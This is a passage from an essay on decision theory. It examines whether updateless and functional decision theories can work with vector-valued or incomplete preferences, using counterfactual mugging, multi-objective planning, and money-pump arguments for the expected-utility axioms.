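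Joyce's theorem fits FDT less neatly than they suggest. A contradiction has probability zero under any probability function, but Joyce's conditions give whatever the agent supposes probability 1. If "this function returns 'both boxes'" counts as a contradiction, no probability function can satisfy both requirements. The theorem does allow an agent to suppose things she is certain are false, which ordinary conditioning doesn't. Joyce points out that someone who has irrevocably decided to take both boxes can still judge that taking one would be better news. But an FDT agent has to treat the other output as a consistent possibility before the theorem applies. Her graph allows this by giving the variable for her output two possible values. So she can use Joyce's theorem to value her hypotheticals once she has them, but not to construct them.

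The single number comes from the axioms about preference. One of them, completeness, requires the agent to compare any two prospects under any two suppositions. Joyce assumes it to simplify the proof and says that it "should ultimately be dispensed with". Completeness alone doesn't guarantee that value can be represented by a single number. Someone who would never accept the slightest extra risk to her life for any amount of money may be able to rank everything, but no real-valued utility function can represent her ranking.

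Some earlier theorems rely on even stronger assumptions. One that Brad Armendt adapted for CDT assumes that some act could make a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and a thousand years of peace. Joyce suggests that trying to think of such an act is futile.

In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, Halpern and Piermont recover an agent's causal judgements from its preferences over interventions in Pearl's sense. An FDT version would presumably need preferences over interventions on the outputs of functions, and it is unclear how anyone would observe those.

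### A list of worlds is not a list of values

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, UDT's utility function U takes a vector of the form ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, which lists one history for each possible world, and returns a single number. The vector input therefore doesn't mean that UDT already allows vector value. In counterfactual mugging, for example, U turns a payer's results on tails and heads into 5,050.

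A version of the mugging with two objectives makes the difference easier to see. (It is an illustration, like the two-objective versions of Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker in this discussion, and doesn't come from the literature.) Suppose that paying Omega on tails costs 100 units of objective B, while Omega's reward on heads is 10,000 units of objective A. The results for an agent who pays are:

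| | Tails (probability ½) | Heads (probability ½) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective A | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Objective B | −100 | 0 | −50 |

Dai's list has one entry for each world, and the agent can use her prior to combine them. A vector value has one entry for each objective, and her prior gives her no way to combine those.

Dai says that a utility function on these lists of histories can always represent an agent's preferences. That is true only if the preferences are complete and meet the other conditions of the representation theorems. When Dai extends the theory to all mathematical structures, he suggests "an ordering or utility function", and an ordering could in principle leave some pairs unranked.

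### Mugging and hitchhiking without a price

Suppose an agent keeps UDT's forecasts but ranks policies by Pareto dominance between their lists of expected values. Paying scores (5,000, −50) and refusing scores (0, 0). Neither policy dominates, because paying is better on A and refusing is better on B. In the original mugging, the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing.

If she updates on the coin, she can rank the options without trading A against B. After tails, paying is worth (0, −100) and refusing is worth (0, 0), so refusing dominates and she has a definite answer when Omega asks for payment. After heads, a disposition to pay is worth (10,000, 0) and a disposition to refuse is worth (0, 0), so paying dominates. An updateless agent averages over both results, and neither option dominates in the average. She has no definite answer until she can say how much B she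 would give up for a unit of A. Paying is better if she would give up more than 0.01.

The same thing happens in Parfit's hitchhiker if the traveller keeps her life and her money separate. With a 99% accurate driver, the policies are worth:

- pay: (0.99 of a life, −$990)
- refuse: (0.01 of a life, $0)

Again, neither dominates. If she values her life at L dollars, paying is better when 0.98 × L is more than $990, which means L is above about $1,010. Paying is also better if life has strict priority over money. Once she is in the city, refusing dominates whatever her life is worth, because she is alive either way.

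An updateless traveller doesn't need to know exactly what her life is worth. If she knows only that it is worth between $100,000 and $10 million, paying is better at every value in that range. Theorists usually represent incomplete preferences this way, with a set of utility functions instead of one, and the agent prefers an option if it has the higher expected value under all of them. A rough exchange rate may also be enough in the mugging.

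Ranking options by lists of averages has an odd consequence, though. Suppose you can have either four apples and four oranges, or a coin toss between ten apples and ten oranges. The toss averages five of each, so it ranks higher. But you might not prefer either ten apples or ten oranges to four of each, and then you would prefer the toss without preferring either of its possible outcomes. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that forbids this by allowing you to prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, the axiom conflicts with Independence, the standard principle that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change how they rank. It treats this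 conflict as a reason to look for a theory without Independence.

This matters more for an updateless agent than for most people, because she ranks policies by averages over worlds and keeps acting on that ranking after she learns which world she is in.

### What does Omega predict when nothing is best?

An agent with a real-valued utility function seldom has to break a tie, because two options are rarely worth exactly the same. But unranked options, like the careers in medicine and music, can stay unranked even when one of them improves slightly. If someone adds 0.01 of B to the value of refusing, the agent compares (5,000, −50) with (0, 0.01), and still neither dominates. So she may often face options she can't rank, and Pareto dominance doesn't tell her which to choose.

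Omega still has to decide whether to reward her on heads. The reward depends on what she would actually do on tails, so Omega needs to know more than that she finds both policies acceptable. As in the graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, the prediction depends on her whole decision rule. That rule includes how she breaks deadlocks, so Omega has to predict that too. How she breaks deadlocks is also part of the function that an FDT agent supposes to have a different output.

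The results can vary a lot depending on how Omega treats agents who randomise. Suppose Omega can read the agent's decision rule perfectly but can't foresee her private coin tosses. It might simulate a coin-tosser with a fresh coin, or it might refuse to reward anyone who randomises.

| How she breaks the deadlock | Omega simulates with a fresh coin | Omega never rewards randomisers |
|---|---|---|
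| Takes the first option alphabetically ("pay") | (5,000, −50) | (5,000, −50) |
| Keeps what she has ("refuse") | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Tosses a private coin on tails | (2,500, −25) | (0, −25) |
| Plans to pay, then applies dominance again on tails | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

If Omega never rewards randomisers, refusing dominates tossing a coin to decide. So picking at random between two undominated policies can give her a dominated result. The last row shows why she has to choose between them once, for the whole policy. If she reconsiders after seeing tails, she refuses, and Omega foresees this.

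Her values don't fully determine how she should break deadlocks. She can reject the coin toss where it is dominated, but choosing between alphabetical order and keeping what she has means choosing between (5,000, −50) and (0, 0) again, so she needs some further rule. One can reply that an arbitrary rule does no harm, since by her own standards neither result is worse than the other. I find that easier to accept for A and B than for the hitchhiker, where a traveller who breaks deadlocks by keeping her money will almost certainly die in the desert. Most people would take that as a sign that she had a price for her life after all.

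Copies of an agent face the problem too. In UDT 1.1, the two copies that must choose different letters already have to break ties in the same way. If value were a vector, copies would have to share a rule for every deadlock, and deadlocks are much more common than exact ties.

### Decision diagrams with unranked outcomes

For problems without predictors, computer scientists have methods for ranking policies when values are only partly ordered. They draw the problem as an influence diagram, a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities. *An Axiomatic Framework for Influence Diagram Computation with Partially Ordered Utilities* (Wilson and Marinescu, 2012) shows how to compute the expected values that no policy beats, at least up to a form of equivalence.

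Their example is an oil prospector who can test a site before deciding whether to drill. The site is dry with probability 0.5, wet with probability 0.3 and soaking with probability 0.2. The test costs 10, and drilling brings in −70, 50 or 200, depending on the oil. If only profit matters, the best policy is to test and then drill unless the result is the worst of three. When environmental damage counts as a second objective, to be kept low, four policies are undominated:

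| Policy | Expected profit | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Test, drill unless the result is the worst | 22.5 | 17.56 |
| Drill without testing | 20 | 14.2 |
| Test, drill only if the result is the best | 11 | 12.78 |
| Neither test nor drill | 0 | 0 |

Wilson and Marinescu also let the prospector choose between policies by rolling a die. If she drills without testing 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing, she expects a profit of 18 and damage of 12.78, which beats the third policy. They say an outside observer sees only what she does and so may be unable to tell that she rolled a die, which is a reasonable assumption about an oil field but not about Omega.

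The algorithm works backwards from the last decision and keeps a set of undominated values at each stage. It can't keep just one, because choices that look acceptable separately can combine badly. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you choose between (3, 0) and (0, 1), on heads, or between (1, 0) and (0, 3), on tails. Neither option in either pair dominates the other. But if your policy is to take (0, 1) on heads and (1, 0) on tails, its expected value is (0.5, 0.5), while the opposite choices would give (1.5, 1.5). Someone who waits for the coin and then takes any undominated option can therefore end up with a dominated policy. This is a reason to choose whole policies even when nobody is predicting you.

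The sets can become enormous. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, generated random problems and allowed twenty minutes for each. With 25 chance variables, five decisions and two objectives, the algorithm solved 12 problems out of 20, and the undominated sets had about 3,700 members on average. With five objectives it solved only one, which had about 25,000. With ten decisions and three objectives it solved none. The averages leave out the problems that defeated the algorithm, so they probably understate the typical size. (Wilson and Marinescu give a figure of about 25,000 for three objectives, where the later paper has about 4,600, from two solved problems.)

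A little information about trade-offs can greatly reduce the number of policies left to consider. If the prospector says that she would drill a site she knew to be wet, she prefers a profit of 50 with damage of 12 to no profit and no damage, which is enough to eliminate the third policy in the table. In the largest two-objective problems with five decisions, one stated trade-off made the average undominated set 38 times smaller. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2017) consider keeping only policies that are best under at least one trade-off compatible with what the agent has said, in *Multi-Objective Influence Diagrams with Possibly Optimal Policies*. If the prospector would give up a fixed amount of profit to avoid each unit of damage, her first policy is best when that amount is below about 0.74, drilling without testing is best from there to about 1.41, and doing nothing is best above that.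 The third policy is never best, so under this rule she could drop it without stating any trade-off.

An updateless agent could use the same definition of an undominated policy, since the definition compares whole policies. But the algorithm works backwards, which relies on what happens on one branch not depending on what the agent would have done on another. In counterfactual mugging, the reward on heads does depend on what the agent would do on tails. If she can't work backwards, she may have to forecast every policy separately, and she may then be unable to rank many of them.

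## Does it matter whether values are combined before or after averaging over possible worlds?

A scalarisation turns every list of values into one number, so an agent who adopts one no longer gets stuck between undominated policies. When she is uncertain about outcomes, she also has to decide when to apply it. She can scalarise the list for each possible outcome and then average the results, or average each objective across outcomes and then scalarise the averages.

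Both methods have names in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where researchers train agents by trial and error on several kinds of reward at once. Let G be the list of totals that a policy produces, which may depend on chance, and let u be the scalarisation. Then:

- expected scalarised returns (scalarising first): E[u(G)]
- scalarised expected returns (averaging first): u(E[G])

If u is a weighted sum, the order makes no difference. Suppose objective A counts twice as much as objective B, and a policy yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Scalarising first gives 2 or 1, which average to 1.5. Averaging first gives (0.5, 0.5), which also scalarises to 1.5, since 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. With other scalarisations, the order can change which policy is best.

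Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, recommends averaging first for a commuter who cares about her average journey over many months, and combining the values first for a patient who will choose a treatment only once. Hayes, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns*, also distinguish policies carried out many times from those carried out once. They complain that most existing algorithms are built for repeated use, although many real decisions are made only once.

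### Specialise or compromise

The following example doesn't come from the literature. Someone tosses a fair coin once. An agent has two objectives and scalarises them by taking the smaller value. She can specialise, which yields (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails, or compromise, which yields (0.4, 0.4) either way.

| | Heads | Tails | Average | Score, scalarising first | Score, averaging first |
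|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Compromise | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If she scalarises first, she compromises, because specialising always leaves one objective at zero. If she averages first, she specialises.

Over a thousand tosses, the disagreement would disappear. Specialising every time would produce totals close to (500, 500), and the smaller total would average about 487, compared with 400 for compromising. But with a single toss, the balanced result (0.5, 0.5) doesn't occur in either world, so an agent who averages first must care about balance *between* possible worlds.

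Specialising dominates compromising when the agent compares averages, so if she discards dominated policies, she would discard compromising, even though it is the best policy when she combines the values into a single number before averaging. Hayes and colleagues found a case like this in Space Traders, a standard test problem with nine policies. One policy was undominated when they compared whole distributions of results, but dominated when they compared averages. Their algorithm therefore keeps the distributions.

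### After the coin lands

Suppose the agent averages first, plans to specialise, and then sees heads. If she updates, tails no longer counts. Specialising is now worth the smaller of 1 and 0, which is 0, and compromising is worth 0.4, so she switches. She would also switch after tails, so she knew before the toss that she would change her mind, and she would have given up almost 0.1 of each objective to prevent it.

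This is the same dynamic inconsistency that updating causes in counterfactual mugging. Hanany and Klibanoff describe dynamic consistency as the main justification for updating by Bayes' rule. That justification works for an agent who maximises ordinary expected utility, but here Bayes' rule makes the agent abandon her plan. People who dislike unknown probabilities face a similar conflict. Galanis (2019) notes in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* that they must give up either dynamic consistency or the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

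A UDT agent gives up the principle. After seeing heads, she still ranks whole policies by her prior, so she specialises. An updateful agent can do the same only if she binds herself or practises resolute choice.

Unlike in counterfactual mugging, nobody predicts her choice, and what she does on heads doesn't affect what happens on tails. She takes (1, 0) on heads because she expects (0, 1) on tails, and the two together are balanced.

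She also has to choose both responses together. If she specialises on heads and compromises on tails, the averages are (0.7, 0.2), which scores 0.2. An agent running UDT 1, who considers one response at a time, might assume that she would compromise on tails and then find that compromising on heads is better too, scoring 0.4 rather than 0.2. She would then miss the policy worth 0.5, which UDT 1.1 finds by comparing all four policies.

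The better policy depends on the prior. If heads has probability p, specialising scores the smaller of p and 1 − p, so it beats compromising only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent that forms its prior after getting a strong hint about the coin would compromise.

### A utility function for the whole list of worlds

Dai's algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* can already express a goal like this, because its utility function applies to the whole list of histories and needn't be a weighted sum over worlds. If a and b are the amounts of the two objectives in each world, the agent in the coin example can use:

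U = the smaller of ½(a on heads) + ½(a on tails) and ½(b on heads) + ½(b on tails)

This is a single real-valued utility function, so the rest of UDT works as before. But the agent can no longer evaluate each world separately. Suppose she can't affect what happens on tails. If tails would bring (0, 1), her best choice on heads is (1, 0), which scores 0.5 overall, while (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.2. If tails would bring (0.4, 0.4), her best choice on heads is (0.4, 0.4), which scores 0.4, while (1, 0) scores 0.2. So she has to know what happens in worlds she can neither reach nor influence, which she could have ignored if each world had its own utility.

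Some goals seem to need this anyway. Dai's *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) imagines that someone copies you in your sleep, and that you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you one vaccine, button B gives you another, and button C gives the first vaccine to the original and the second to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works, so you press C. You can't value getting the first vaccine on its own, because its value depends on which one your counterpart gets. But both people here exist in the same world, so caring about how their results combine is less strange than caring about a world where the coin landed differently.

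Dai's formula applies U before averaging over the agent's mathematical uncertainty, and this order matters for goals like these. Suppose a distant digit of π replaces the coin, and a single program calculates the digit and hands out the results. The agent is then unsure how one program will run, so the formula scores each possible history and averages the scores. Specialising is worth 0 and compromising is worth 0.4. An agent who cares about balance between worlds would specialise on a coin but compromise on a digit of π, even if she gave both results probability ½ in each case. Someone who finds this difference arbitrary would have to change the formula as well as the utility function.

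### A car and two children

Moral philosophers and economists have a similar dispute about whether fairness concerns people's chances or their outcomes. The economist Peter Diamond raised the issue in 1967 as an objection to John Harsanyi's view that social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If a benefit can go to only one of two people, an equally weighted sum is the same whether we give it to the first person or toss a coin for it. Diamond thought tossing the coin was better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

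*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) discusses a case with the same structure, in which a parent can give a car to only one of two children. We can assume the car is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and scalarise by taking the smaller of the two children's values. A third option, in which a coin flip decides whether both children get cars or neither does, illustrates the other side of the dispute.

| | Heads | Tails | Sum of averages | Scalarising first | Averaging first |
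|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the car to the son | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for the car | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss for two cars or none | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The weighted sum gives all three options the same score. Averaging first ranks both coin tosses above simply choosing the son, because they give the children equal chances. If we scalarise first, equal results raise the score, so only the option under which the children share the same fate ranks above the others.

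Someone who cares about results can object that a lost chance is no use to a child without a car. A parent who cares about chances has a further problem if she updates on the coin toss. Once the coin has landed in her son's favour, giving him the car scores 0 and tossing again scores 0.5, so she tosses again, and then has the same reason to toss once more. An updateless parent gives the car to the winner of the first toss, because her policy has already given each child an equal chance.

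Benja Fallenstein, whose defence of expected utility *On The Independence Axiom* discusses, has another answer, which is that if the parent cares how she picked the child, her description of each outcome should include that. "He got the car after a fair toss" can then be better than "he got the car because I favoured him", and the parent no longer has a reason to toss again. This seems natural in the car example, but it is more awkward for the agent who specialises, since her description of the heads outcome would have to include what she would have received on tails. Dai's list of histories already contains that information.

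### What the agent has to remember

Inconsistency can also arise without chance. In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, an agent first receives (1, 0) and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4). The agent's scalarisation adds the squares of the two totals. From the start, the choices lead to (1, 6), worth 37, and (5, 4), worth 41, so the agent plans to take (4, 4). But if it counts only future rewards when it reaches the second step, (0, 6) is worth 36 and (4, 4) is worth 32, so it switches to (0, 6). Both orders of aggregation have this problem because the example involves no uncertainty.

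This agent only needs to remember that she already has (1, 0). *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) shows how much such a memory can help. The agent in its example receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, then chooses between another (4, 0) and another (0, 4). She scalarises before averaging, and her score is the smaller of her two totals. If she remembers what she received, she picks the opposite and always scores 4. Without the memory, she scores 0 half the time and averages 2.

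An agent like this has to keep observing its rewards even after it has stopped learning. That is easy in a video game, but a robot may train in a laboratory with thermal cameras and motion sensors that a customer's home won't have. A learned estimate of the reward may not be good enough. In this example the estimate would be the average, (2, 2), so the agent couldn't tell from it which objective is short. If a guaranteed (3, 3) had been available, the agent should have taken it, so Vamplew and Foale advise training with the estimated rewards whenever the real ones won't be available later.

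If the agent averages first, she doesn't need the memory here. She can choose her second reward by tossing a coin, which makes the averages (4, 4) and the score 4. Rodriguez-Soto proves more generally that when an agent averages first and some policy is best from a given state, there is also a best policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to randomise. Remembering her rewards wouldn't help the agent in the coin example either, since she has received nothing when the coin lands. She has to consider what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

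Some scalarisations have no best policy. Rodriguez-Soto describes an agent that gets (1, 0) with a probability p that it chooses, and (0, 1) otherwise. The agent averages these outcomes before applying its scalarisation, which is half the first objective plus all of the second, with a bonus of 1 if the first is above zero. Any positive p scores 2 − p/2, so a smaller positive p is always better, but p = 0 loses the bonus and scores only 1. A UDT agent with this goal would therefore have no best policy to find, and a predictor who knew only that the agent picks the best policy could not predict what it would do.

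The problem arises because the scalarisation jumps at zero. Rodriguez-Soto proves that every state of a finite problem has a best policy if the scalarisation is continuous and the agent averages first. If the agent scalarises first, his proof relies on a conjecture about which totals an agent can reach without memory.

It is harder to guarantee one policy that is best from *every* state. If the agent averages first, any increasing function of a weighted sum is enough to guarantee such a policy. If she scalarises first, Rodriguez-Soto's guarantee covers only weighted sums, with or without an added constant. He calls a policy contradictory when it is best at the start but not later on, and suggests that a designer who finds no policy best from every state may want to change the scalarisation. A supporter of UDT needn't agree, because under UDT the agent should judge her later choices by the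 plan she would have made at the start.

### One day of play

Even a weighted sum can lead to inconsistency if the objectives have different discount rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, imagines someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and she discounts play by half for each day she has to wait. A day of work is worth 0.3, and she discounts it by only a tenth. She adds the two values together:

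| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

She plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow she faces the same table, so she plays again and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no ordinary (Markovian) reward function, which depends only on the current state and act, can solve this problem in general. He requires the combined preferences to satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, to be dynamically consistent, and to be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. The method of combining them must also work for any set of objectives and give each objective some influence.

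By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value must then be a weighted sum. Take two plans for tomorrow onwards that are equally good for play but differ by D for work, and let w be the weight on work. Tomorrow, the difference between the plans is worth w × D. Today, it is worth 0.9 × w × D, so the combined preferences must discount by 0.9. But the same argument with two plans that differ only in play shows that the combined preferences must discount by 0.5, which is a contradiction.

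The contradiction disappears if the weights depend on history. Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by its own discount factor every day. After the first day, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so she goes to work. The agent has to remember only one extra number for each objective.

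These weights carry the first day's preferences forward, so a UDT agent who started with those preferences would behave the same way. Pitis doesn't think consistency always justifies this, because the preferences of the first day, or the first generation, then determine the choices of everyone who comes later. He proposes "historical discounting", in which current weights gradually replace the inherited ones. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how slowly this happens.

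He applies it to someone who gradually comes to prefer an occasional day of play. With η = 1, she plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by her first-day standards. With η = 0.9, she plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. With η = 0, she plays for five days before settling into the same routine, and the value falls to 2.635. So she can adapt to her new tastes and lose little by her original standards, but only by giving up strict consistency. An updateless agent corresponds to η = 1, so what it does on every later day depends on which day counts as its first.

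## Do the arguments for a single utility function bind an updateless agent?

Agents who average outcomes before reducing them to a single number, or who leave some options unranked, often have to stick to a plan they would like to abandon. An ordinary expected utility maximiser has this problem only if someone is predicting her. Many philosophers and economists conclude that something is wrong with the preferences of the first two kinds of agent. Their main evidence is examples in which such an agent pays for something she could have kept for free.

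### The dean's three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example from the 1950s. An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because the title is grander and the pay only slightly lower, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A dean who knows this charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the academic is back to his original offer and has lost $60, and the dean can start again.

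An academic who foresees all three swaps will stop after the first, so Gustafsson changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to end the meeting and let the academic keep his full professorship for $20. If he refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and then the assistant post. The academic works backwards. At the last offer he would take the assistant post over the full one. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave him with the assistant post, and he prefers the associate post to that, so he would accept the second offer. But he prefers a full professorship less $20 to the associate post, so he accepts the first offer and pays to keep a post he could have kept for free by refusing all three.

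Each of the agent's choices makes sense given what he expects to do next, so Gustafsson blames the agent's preferences. He argues that preferences are irrational if they would lead an otherwise rational person, who knew all the offers in advance, to pay for what she already had. He isn't predicting that this will happen to anyone. He applies this test to the four axioms from which expected utility theory follows: completeness, transitivity (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z), independence and continuity.

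### Paying a dollar to stay a doctor

The argument for completeness uses an agent who can't rank a career in music (B) against either a career in medicine (A+) or the same medical career with $1 less pay (A). She holds A+ and swaps it for B, since she doesn't prefer A+ to B. Then she swaps B for A, since she doesn't prefer B to A, and ends up a dollar worse off.

Nothing in her preferences forces her to do this, because she could equally well have stopped at B. Gustafsson also thinks that a careful agent would refuse the first swap, which might leave her with something worse than A+ and can't leave her with anything she prefers to it. But the same caution makes her lose money when she faces a longer series of offers. She starts with medicine at full pay, and accepting any offer ends the series:

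1. medicine less $1
2. medicine less $2
3. music at full pay
4. music less $1

At the fourth offer she might take either career, since she can't rank medicine against music less $1. If she refuses the third offer, she therefore risks getting music less $1 instead of music at full pay, with no chance of anything she likes better, so she would accept music. The second offer is then a choice between medicine less $2 and music, and she might take either. So refusing the first offer risks medicine less $2, again with no chance of anything she prefers to medicine less $1. She therefore accepts the first offer, paying $1 for a career she already had.

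### Keeping to the plan without ranking music

Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that she needs only one extra rule, which is never to take something worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up A+ for B, she keeps B. In the longer series, once she has refused music at full pay, she won't later accept music at $1 less, so she can safely refuse all four offers and remain a doctor.

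If her preferences are transitive and she looks ahead, this rule never makes her act against them. To do that, it would have to forbid some option B because B is worse than the A+ she turned down, and leave her with an option C that is even worse than B. But then everything ahead of her was worse than A+, and she wouldn't have turned A+ down. The rule doesn't make her rank the careers either. If someone offers her a single choice tomorrow between music and medicine less $1, she can still take either.

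An agent who gives up what she has only for something better can miss an improvement. Suppose she holds A and can swap it for B, and then B for A+. She would refuse the first swap because B is not better than A. If she instead compares where whole sequences of swaps end, she sees that A+ is better than A and makes the first swap. She can then stop at B or go on to A+.

This is a mild form of resolute choice. It resembles updatelessness, but a resolute agent can update her beliefs freely, so long as she keeps to the plan she adopted. A UDT agent needn't have adopted a plan, because she can work out which policy is best by her prior whenever she acts. Both agents seem able to escape every money pump, because an agent who is pumped follows a worse policy than another she could have followed.

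The doctor can escape without refusing anything she prefers, but the academic has to turn down the assistant post at the end, although he likes it better than the contract he keeps. Updatelessness doesn't justify this refusal, because he learns nothing during the meeting and had the same preference before it began. He also has no best policy, since for each of the three contracts, he prefers another. Gustafsson describes a rule that could help, which excludes an option if another beats both that option and everything that option beats. The rule excludes paying $20 for the full professorship and permits all three free contracts, but to use it the academic needs more than his preferences between pairs.

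### Six ways to be resolute

Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments.

| How the agent keeps to her plan | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| She follows it even when she prefers not to | Her preferences already cover everything she cares about, so acting against them is irrational |
| She changes her preferences to fit it | Then the original preferences were at fault |
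| She becomes unable to depart from it | She plainly can depart from it, and tying her hands is an extra option that the problem doesn't include |
| She has a higher-order preference for steadfastness | That belongs among her ordinary preferences |
| She counts "I kept to my plan" as part of the outcome | An old plan is no reason in itself, and options she has lost are sunk costs |
| She follows it unless she prefers not to | If she doesn't prefer to follow it, departing isn't irrational |

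Most of these objections don't apply to a UDT agent, because she doesn't change her preferences, restrict her later choices, or value steadfastness. The first objection applies to the academic but not to the doctor.

The last row matters most because Gustafsson grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required agents to be resolute in this way. He denies that rationality requires this. Suppose the doctor planned to refuse every offer and has reached the fourth. Her only reason for not planning to end up with music less $1 was that she could have had music at full pay. She no longer has that option, so he sees nothing irrational in taking music less $1 now.

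After refusing music, a UDT agent still has a reason not to take music less $1. She compares whole policies, and refusing music in order to take music less $1 is a worse policy than accepting music. Gustafsson's argument assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that an option's rational status can't depend on parts of the problem the agent can no longer reach. UDT conflicts with this principle because it recommends paying after tails in counterfactual mugging.

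This does not show that the argument begs the question. In counterfactual mugging, the reward on heads depends on what the agent does on tails, which gives her a reason to consider heads. At the fourth offer, however, her answer affects only her own career. An agent with a real-valued utility function can usually update in problems like this without changing what she does, so one could accept UDT's treatment of predictors and still accept separability when nobody is predicting. Gustafsson's argument would then apply. To resist it, an updateless agent must hold that lost options matter even when nothing else depends on her answer. UDT's formula does compare policies in this way, but the usual examples in its favour give no independent support for doing so here.

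She could also avoid arguing about what is irrational. A program that always carries out an undominated policy won't lose the dollar, whether or not departing from the policy would have been a mistake. That answers the objection that incomplete preferences will cost her money, but it doesn't answer Gustafsson, whose claim is about which preferences are rational.

### A pump that needs a coin

Independence says that mixing two options with the same third option, Z, doesn't change how they rank. For any probability p between 0 and 1:

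if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z

The agent who plans to specialise averages first and then takes the smaller average, which violates the independence axiom. She prefers (0.4, 0.4) to (1, 0). But if each is mixed with an even chance of (0, 1), the averages become (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5), and she prefers the second.

Gustafsson's pump for such preferences has the same structure as one by the economist Peter Hammond. Applied to this agent, it starts with her holding a ticket that pays (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. A trader offers to swap it for one that pays (0.9, 0) on heads and (0, 0.9) on tails. If she refuses and the coin lands heads, he will offer her (0.4, 0.4) in place of her (1, 0).

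| Policy | Heads | Tails | Score by her prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the first swap | (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) | 0.45 |
| Refuse it, then swap on heads | (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 1) | 0.2 |
| Refuse both swaps | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

If she updates, she knows she will swap after heads, so refusing the first offer is worth 0.2 to her and accepting it is worth 0.45. She accepts, and gives up 0.1 whichever way the coin lands. An updateless agent with the same values refuses both offers and loses nothing.

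Hammond's general argument derives independence from dynamic consistency and the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. The updateless agent rejects that principle, so she can violate independence without changing her mind halfway. Here, unlike at the doctor's fourth offer, she learns something between her choices, and UDT requires her not to condition on it. But the trader isn't predicting her, so she still needs a reason to care how her result on heads would have balanced against a result on tails.

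### Why should the other world matter?

In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai says the ordinary reason for accepting the axiom is that only one possible world is actual, so what happens in the others shouldn't affect what you want in this one. He argues that this reason fails in cases like the two vaccines, where both copies are actual. One could instead describe each option by its results for everybody, but then the probability of being a particular copy no longer affects the decision.

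The post raised one of the problems that led to UDT, which Dai described about two months later. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov extended the point to every kind of uncertainty, arguing that agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. He called independence an approximation, "adequate for our low-intelligence times". A sceptic replied that if your possible futures seem to interact, you have described them wrongly, and that in counterfactual mugging you should keep your $100 because the game is over.

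The sceptic is partly right. In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent appears to violate independence only if one applies the axiom to her acts after the coin lands tails. An agent who maximises the average of a real-valued utility obeys the axiom when choosing between whole policies. UDT therefore removes a popular argument for independence without requiring anyone to violate it. The agent with the ticket does violate it, because her score for a whole gamble isn't an average of scores for its outcomes.

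She could try to restore the axiom with Benja Fallenstein's reply about the parent and the car, by describing the outcome on heads so that it includes what would have happened on tails. Gustafsson warns that if agents can divide outcomes as finely as they like, no behaviour will violate any axiom. He would distinguish two outcomes only if a rational person could care about the difference, but he allows the distinction for a mother who tosses a coin to be fair to her children. An agent who cares about balance between heads and tails can argue for the same distinction, though it is harder to say whom her balance benefits.

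### What the theorems take for granted

The "coherence theorems" don't prove, as people sometimes say, that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy. Some of them, including those of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and of Leonard Savage, are representation theorems like Joyce's, which don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can lose money for certain, but they concern her beliefs rather than her values. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possibility a positive probability, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

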